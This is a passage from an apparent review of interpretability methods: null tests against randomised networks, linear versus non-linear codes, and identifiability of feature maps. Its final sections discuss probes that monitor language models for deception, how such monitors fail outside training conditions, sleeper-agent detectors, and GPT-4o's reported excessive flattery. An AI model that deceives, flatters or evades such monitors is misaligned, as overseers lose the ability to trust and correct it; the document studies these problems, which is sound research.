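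Later work supports the view that choosing and naming features is a large part of the problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features whose activity matches the words associated with them from features that make the model produce those words. Features that produce the words steered the model much better than features that only match them, which often steered poorly even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

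*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got better results by matching features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. The study also filtered features by their likely effect on the output, but dropping this filter made little difference. Correlation with a good label was thus a better guide to a feature's effects than *AxBench* might suggest. But the study kept only the 50 best matches that passed its filters, and the method relies on human labels, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

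### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 10,000 places where nothing is happening, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will look significant.

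Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem in a deeper form. In a BERT model with random weights, they found several directions that correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove every such finding, because a random network preserves information about the text, and some of that information predicts sentiment.

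They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, much like a drug's effect estimated from a sample of patients. The researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The best explanation e minimises

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

where q is a question and D measures the error. For a circuit, the questions might be what the network outputs after various ablations. Researchers would then report how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the data do not identify a single one.

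A simpler part of the proposal is to test each finding against a *null hypothesis*, for example that a random network would give a result at least as good. The researcher randomises the network B times, applies the same method to each version, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on a trained network predicts the sentiment of 1,000 reviews with 80% accuracy. Guessing would rarely score above 53%, so the probe does far better than chance. The researcher then trains the same probe on 20 randomised networks. Eighteen score between 65% and 78%, one scores 81% and one 82%. The p-value is (1 + 2) / 21 = 0.14, so the trained network's score is not significantly higher than the randomised networks' scores at the usual 5% level. If none of the 20 had reached 80%, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048.

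With only 20 random networks, a trained network must beat all of them to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who tests 12 layers also faces the same problem as the salmon study, since more tests give more chances of a false positive. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, giving 0.42%, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 20 randomised versions of BERT. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

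### What a random network is a fair baseline for

A random network has the same architecture as the trained one and receives the same inputs. It usually keeps all the information in those inputs (as explained in the section on probes). It is therefore a fair baseline for testing whether training produced a result, such as making parts of speech easier to read from the network.

A random network is a poor baseline for the claim that a trained network contains certain information, because both may contain it. Failing the test also doesn't show that the trained network ignores the information. A model might judge reviews by a few words such as "awful", which a probe could read just as well in a random network. The model would still depend on those words, and only an intervention could show it. A random network is not a useful comparison for that intervention because it cannot do the task. Heap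 and colleagues had this problem when they measured how much replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions harmed a model's predictions. The measure was meaningless for random models, whose predictions were already very poor.

Passing the test is also only a first step, and Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar. Two incompatible explanations can both do better on the trained network than on random ones. An alignment map might score higher on a trained network because training gave the map more distinctions to exploit, even if the network does not use the proposed algorithm.

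The result also depends on what is randomised. Keeping the trained word vectors tests what the later layers add, while randomising them as well tests the whole model. In the study by Heap and colleagues, random networks with weights of the same average size as the trained ones resembled the trained model more closely than networks at the start of training did. Méloux and colleagues also suggest shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random. Shuffling the labels tests only whether they are related to the activations, so a random network can pass. A random rotation can test a claim about single neurons but not one about directions, because a linear probe can be rotated to match the activations.

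A trained network can be a stricter baseline than a random one. Ravichander and colleagues, for example, trained networks on sentences whose tense never varied. Those networks had also learned their task, so a difference between them and ordinary trained networks would have been evidence about tense in particular rather than training in general.

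## Which limits on the map can be justified

A comparison with random networks can show that training made a difference, but researchers still have to decide which maps to allow. If they allow every invertible map, every algorithm fits. Any narrower choice needs a reason, because a limit that excludes false matches may also exclude the code the network uses.

### Linear codes and the layers that read them

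The most common limit is linearity, usually justified by what a neuron in the next layer can compute. Such a neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, then applies a simple non-linear function. If a concept lies along a direction, one neuron can read it by using that direction as its weights. If the concept is whether two activations have the same sign, as in an earlier example, the network needs several neurons to compute it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that networks may tend to learn linear codes because so much of their arithmetic is linear.

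The *linear representation hypothesis* concerns how far they do so, and it has several versions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover that feature. Lee and colleagues would replace both with claims about one feature in one model, at one layer and on one dataset, with a stated tolerance for error. Researchers would also have to say whether they mean that a linear map can decode the feature or that the model uses it.

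The mathematical case for linearity is narrower than many papers imply. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known proofs cover only the last layer, where the model multiplies the activations by a matrix to score possible next words. But experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how such codes form during training. Take a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. Let u_red be the difference between its average activations for red squares and red circles, and u_blue the same difference for blue ones. Their cosine similarity, α, is 1 if a single direction represents shape in both colours. In a simplified linear network, α ends at

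α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the outputs the network has to learn. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. It reaches 1 only if one of them is 0. In a deeper image network, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

This matters for probes. If a probe learns shape from red objects only, its error rate on blue ones is approximately

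Φ(−αd / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the length of u_blue and σ is the spread of the blue objects' scores. When d is four times σ, the error is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0. A concept can thus look perfectly linear in one context and have a different direction in another. Yang and colleagues also proved that common non-linear activation functions reduce this alignment. Removing that step helped probes generalise in Gemma 4, a language model, and in the image model DINOv3.

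### Othello boards, onions and circles

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on the moves of Othello games and concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reported that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. When they relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes reached 99%.

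A black piece is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. To get a piece's colour from the new labels, a probe must combine whether the piece is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which is the same-sign problem again. The model did encode the board linearly, but by "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour, which researchers had tried first. Requiring linearity was useful because it eventually led to a better description of the model. But it would have misled anyone who took the failure of the first linear probes to mean that the model did not represent the board. And if researchers may keep changing the labels until a linear probe succeeds, their choice of labels brings back the flexibility that requiring linearity was meant to limit.

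Relabelling doesn't always help. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks give each symbol a direction and encode its position in the sequence by the vector's order of magnitude along that direction. In a simplified example, if A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the second symbol is shrunk by a factor of ten before being added to the first, then AB is (1, 0.1) and BA is (0.1, 1).

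| Sequence | Sum | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | A |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B |

The four sums lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four right. But a network could recover the second symbol by identifying the first and subtracting it. Because this resembles peeling an onion, such codes are called *onion representations*. Someone who allowed only linear maps would conclude that the network had partly lost the second symbol, even though the network later repeats it correctly.

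Circular codes are a less clear counterexample. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced around the circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). A linear probe can still pick out Monday, the only day whose first coordinate is above 0.8. But Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so swapping it between them changes nothing. No single direction represents the day, although the two coordinates together do.

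Lee and colleagues count this as evidence against the strong hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues call the same codes multi-dimensional *linear* features, because a rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle, which lets distributed alignment search (DAS) swap both coordinates at once. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) attributes such differences to the hypothesis itself, which it describes as a family of hypotheses with different criteria for which representations count as the same.

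### Non-linear codes in language models

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where a pretrained large language model encoded a causal variable non-linearly. Several later results come close to providing one.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants submitted maps for finding causal variables in four pretrained language models, and the organisers scored them with interchange interventions. One team improved significantly by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The models may therefore encode some variables non-linearly, but the maps may also have done part of the computation. The hidden test for indirect object identification (IOI) used names absent from the public data. This guards against memorised names but is not a complete safeguard, since Sutter and colleagues' reversible map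 also scored 100% on new names in a trained model.

Steering provides other evidence. On the circle of days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where there is no day. Its midpoint is only about a fifth as far from the centre as the days are. Moving along the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether the shape of a model's activations has a causal role. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line gave predictions that matched none of the intended distributions, while steering along the curve gave predictions much closer to them.

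In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how curved activation spaces are by dividing the distance between two points along the data by the straight-line distance between them. The curvature was substantial and varied between concepts. Their non-linear method steered better than a linear one based on principal components, especially where the curvature was strong. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) steered two language models towards the centres of local regions instead of along fixed directions. In most settings, this worked better than steering with the difference in means or with sparse autoencoders.

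These results are good evidence against treating every concept as one direction. They are weaker evidence against rotations, because a curve can lie inside a linear subspace of a few dimensions, and swapping the whole subspace would move an activation from one point on the curve to another. The same may apply to the spirals that Lee and colleagues list for numbers in three language models.

Linear maps face a more serious problem if a model has learned a relation that no linear map reproduces. Merullo and colleagues tried to predict a model's representation of a relation's object from its representation of the subject. Lee and colleagues report that linear maps worked for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier researchers had found that models had learned both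 kinds of fact well. Linearity may therefore depend on how often a fact appears in the training data, in which case a linear map would tend to miss rarer facts.

Linear maps are a reasonable starting point for a search, but they can produce false matches, as parasite features show, and they can miss variables that are present.

### Maps that must work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues think that linearity may matter mainly as a sign of something else. If we cared only about a fixed list of inputs and outputs, they argue, it is hard to see what more we could ask of an explanation than a match under some flexible map. But we observe only a small sample of what a system does, and tasks are open-ended, so a good explanation should help predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

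Their example is a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, whatever state represented "same" for faces does not represent sameness in general. A network likewise has to assign new inputs to the right values of its variables by itself. It is unlikely to do so if the variables exist only through a contrived map, and more likely if they are part of how it works. Linear maps may be preferable because they tend to find variables of the second kind.

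Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such variables do help with prediction. They asked whether one can tell from a model's activations if its answer to an unfamiliar prompt will be right. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, has four steps:

1. Choose a known algorithm for the task, and use DAS to find the subspace that holds one of its variables.
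2. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations in that subspace.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A low count suggests that the model did not compute the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably wrong.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and changed each task in ways that should not matter but lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones in five of the ten tests. The probe was trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last word of the prompt, and the confidence column shows the best of four methods that use the model's output probabilities.

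| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison | Currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI | Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about cities | Examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction | Rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

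Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The price task shows why testing on new inputs matters. On familiar prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907, so a researcher using only those prompts would have preferred the probe. When the currency changed, the probe lost most of its advantage over guessing.

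The location of the activations mattered as well as the method. When prices contained typing errors, a probe on the causal variables scored 0.862, while the same kind of probe on the rest of the activations scored 0.597.

Huang and colleagues found that representations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted the model's correctness better, until IIA was close to 1. Near 1, some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the better predictor when two candidate subspaces have similar IIA.

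The method also depends on knowing the algorithm. On familiar exam questions, the model's confidence scored higher (0.810) than counterfactual simulation (0.785). These questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format, so the known algorithm describes only a small part of how the model answers them.

Requiring a map to generalise can rule out a correct explanation. Suppose a model compares prices in dollars using one subspace and prices in lira using another. A map fitted to dollars would fail on lira, yet it would describe the dollar mechanism correctly. The failure means that the explanation doesn't extend to lira, not that it is wrong. A sufficiently flexible map may also generalise because it has learned to do the task itself. Testing on new inputs is still more informative than limiting the map's form, because it doesn't assume what kind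 of code the network uses.

### Templates from linguistics

Another way to limit the search is to decide beforehand which variables to look for. Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose taking these variables from linguistics. They would allow only maps onto subspaces that fit a known rule of the language, treat that rule as a hypothesis about the model's causal structure, and test it with interventions. They would also measure how localised the resulting representation is.

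One of their examples is nasal assimilation, in which an "n" changes to match the consonant after it. The "n" in "sen" stays the same before "de", but before "ge" it becomes ŋ, the sound at the end of "sing". If a model has a feature for this rule, switching the feature off should make it produce "senge" with an ordinary "n", and switching it on in the wrong place should produce "seŋde". Both predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. For the Turkish form "kitapta", they expect neither intervention to change the pronunciation, so evidence for a vowel harmony rule would have to come from a change in a particular internal variable.

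Such templates would exclude a variable that records a coin toss and the invented rule that a subject's gender determines the number of the verb, which linear maps appeared to find in language models. But a sound template may not describe the model. Carrying is a standard part of addition, yet the evidence suggests that Llama's apparent carry variable was a parasite feature.

Templates can also exclude the right answer. A theory of Othello that described the board in terms of black and white pieces would have led researchers away from "mine" and "yours". Salhan and Voudouris offer their examples as predictions, so we don't yet know how often models follow linguists' rules. The approach seems safest when it adds tests that an explanation could fail, and riskier when it stops researchers from considering other explanations.

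### Assumptions that leave only one map

Statisticians would ask under what assumptions the data single out one map. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state such assumptions, because without them there are always rivals. Suppose an encoder r turns activations x into a list of features, and a decoder q turns the features back into activations. For any invertible function a,

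q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

We can therefore replace the encoder with r followed by a⁻¹, and the decoder with a followed by q, and get an exactly equally good reconstruction. If the original features seemed to mean "speech" and "music", each new feature might mix the two.

More varied data can rule out some rival maps. *Sparse shift autoencoders*, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from pairs of texts that differ in unknown concepts. Suppose changing both the sentiment and the topic of a review shifts the activations by (1, 1). If sentiment and topic always change together, we can't tell from the data how much of the shift comes from each. But if some pairs differ only in sentiment, and their activations shift by (1, 0), then the remaining (0, 1) comes from topic. If the pairs are varied enough and the method's other assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts, apart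 from their order and scale.

The guarantee fails for concepts that never vary separately, and ordinary text may contain many such pairs. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, so telling them apart requires a magnet. The guarantee also applies to whatever varied in the data, which may not be what the researcher had in mind.

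Some differences between maps do not matter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves which ones are harmless when each concept occupies a block of several features. One can re-express the features within each block in any invertible way, and then reorder the features, without breaking any causal abstraction built on those blocks, as long as one keeps track of which features belong to which concept. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction.

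Their example of a harmful change uses two features, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1 and each represent one concept. Replace them with

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. No information is lost, because x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. But reading the first concept now takes both new features. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, so the edit depends on the second concept and no longer sets anything to a fixed value. A limit that allowed changes within blocks and forbade mixing between them would exclude this map.

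Zaghw and colleagues also trained one autoencoder, and then ten more, on artificial data with known concepts. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. Edits to a concept in the original autoencoder transferred to all four with an error of at most 0.012 of the data's variance, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction.

This supports the claim that whole blocks, unlike the features inside them, can keep their meaning across models. But the theorem assumes the blocks and a perfect abstraction. Finding them is most of the problem in a language model, and the theorem does not establish whether a researcher has found the right ones. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that someone must choose the variables before causal inference can begin, and that causal inference cannot then validate the choice.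 This is a fair point about the formal results, though experiments can still show that some choices predict a model's behaviour better than others.

### Choosing the map for its purpose

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about comparing brains with computer models, which they often do by fitting a linear regression between neural recordings and the model's features. Geiger and colleagues mention two opposing criticisms of this practice. Thobani and colleagues (2025) suggest that arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, since a regression may mix features freely and make a poor model of the brain look good. Ivanova and colleagues (2022) suggest that linear maps may be needlessly restrictive, and that the right kind of map depends on the research goal. For example, a device that moves a cursor according to brain activity can use any map that predicts the intended movement, but to claim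 that the next brain area can use some information, researchers need a map that this area could plausibly compute.

If developers use a probe only to monitor a language model for deception, it needs to correlate reliably with deception. As with the detector for sleeper agents, the network doesn't have to use the information the probe reads, and the probe may do some of the computation itself.

However, the correlation must hold where developers use the monitor. A probe trained on answers from a model told to lie might detect the instructions, and miss a model that lies without them. The probe must also be very accurate if deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Intervening on the model would not reveal either of these problems.

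Developers who edit the model to make it honest need control over its behaviour, so they have to show that changing the activations changes the behaviour, that the change holds on new prompts, and that the model keeps its other abilities. They do not have to show that the model ordinarily uses the same pathway, since an edit can work by creating a new one, as ROME's edits apparently do. That evidence would matter only if they also claimed to have found where the model's dishonesty comes from.

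Joshi and colleagues suggest how precisely a map must identify its features for three uses:

| Use | What may remain undetermined |
|---|---|
| Classifying inputs into two groups | Any invertible linear mixing of the features, plus a constant |
| Steering | Mixing within the group of features that make up the concept |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Only the order and scale of individual features |

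A linear classifier can undo linear mixing by adjusting its weights, so it can use any of the mixed versions. But changing one fact without affecting its neighbours requires separating the features. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question how little identification is enough in practice.

Some researchers would judge all interpretability work by its uses. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued for *pragmatic interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should pick a measurable task that stands in for their ultimate goal and judge a method by the model's behaviour on that task. A sparse autoencoder with good reconstruction or plausible feature names, for example, would not be judged useful unless it helped with the task. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) also favours methods with a clear path from analysis to better models,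 but warns that this could narrow the field. Potts, who helped develop DAS, had no success story in AI safety to cite at that time. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, for instance, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had traced the problem to particular activations.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass that task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed, steering vectors that became badly calibrated on new inputs, and edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt. In their view, knowing which assumptions a method relies on would let researchers predict such failures before deployment.

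The reply is strongest for uses where a failure would be serious and the real situation is hard to test. But a stated assumption can still be false, and it is hard to check whether a language model's training data varied all the relevant concepts separately. Varied tests can also rule out rival explanations without a proof. For example, developers can try a deception probe on models that lie for many different reasons, with and without instructions to lie. They then learn whether the probe detects more than the instructions, even if they never identify the feature it relies on.
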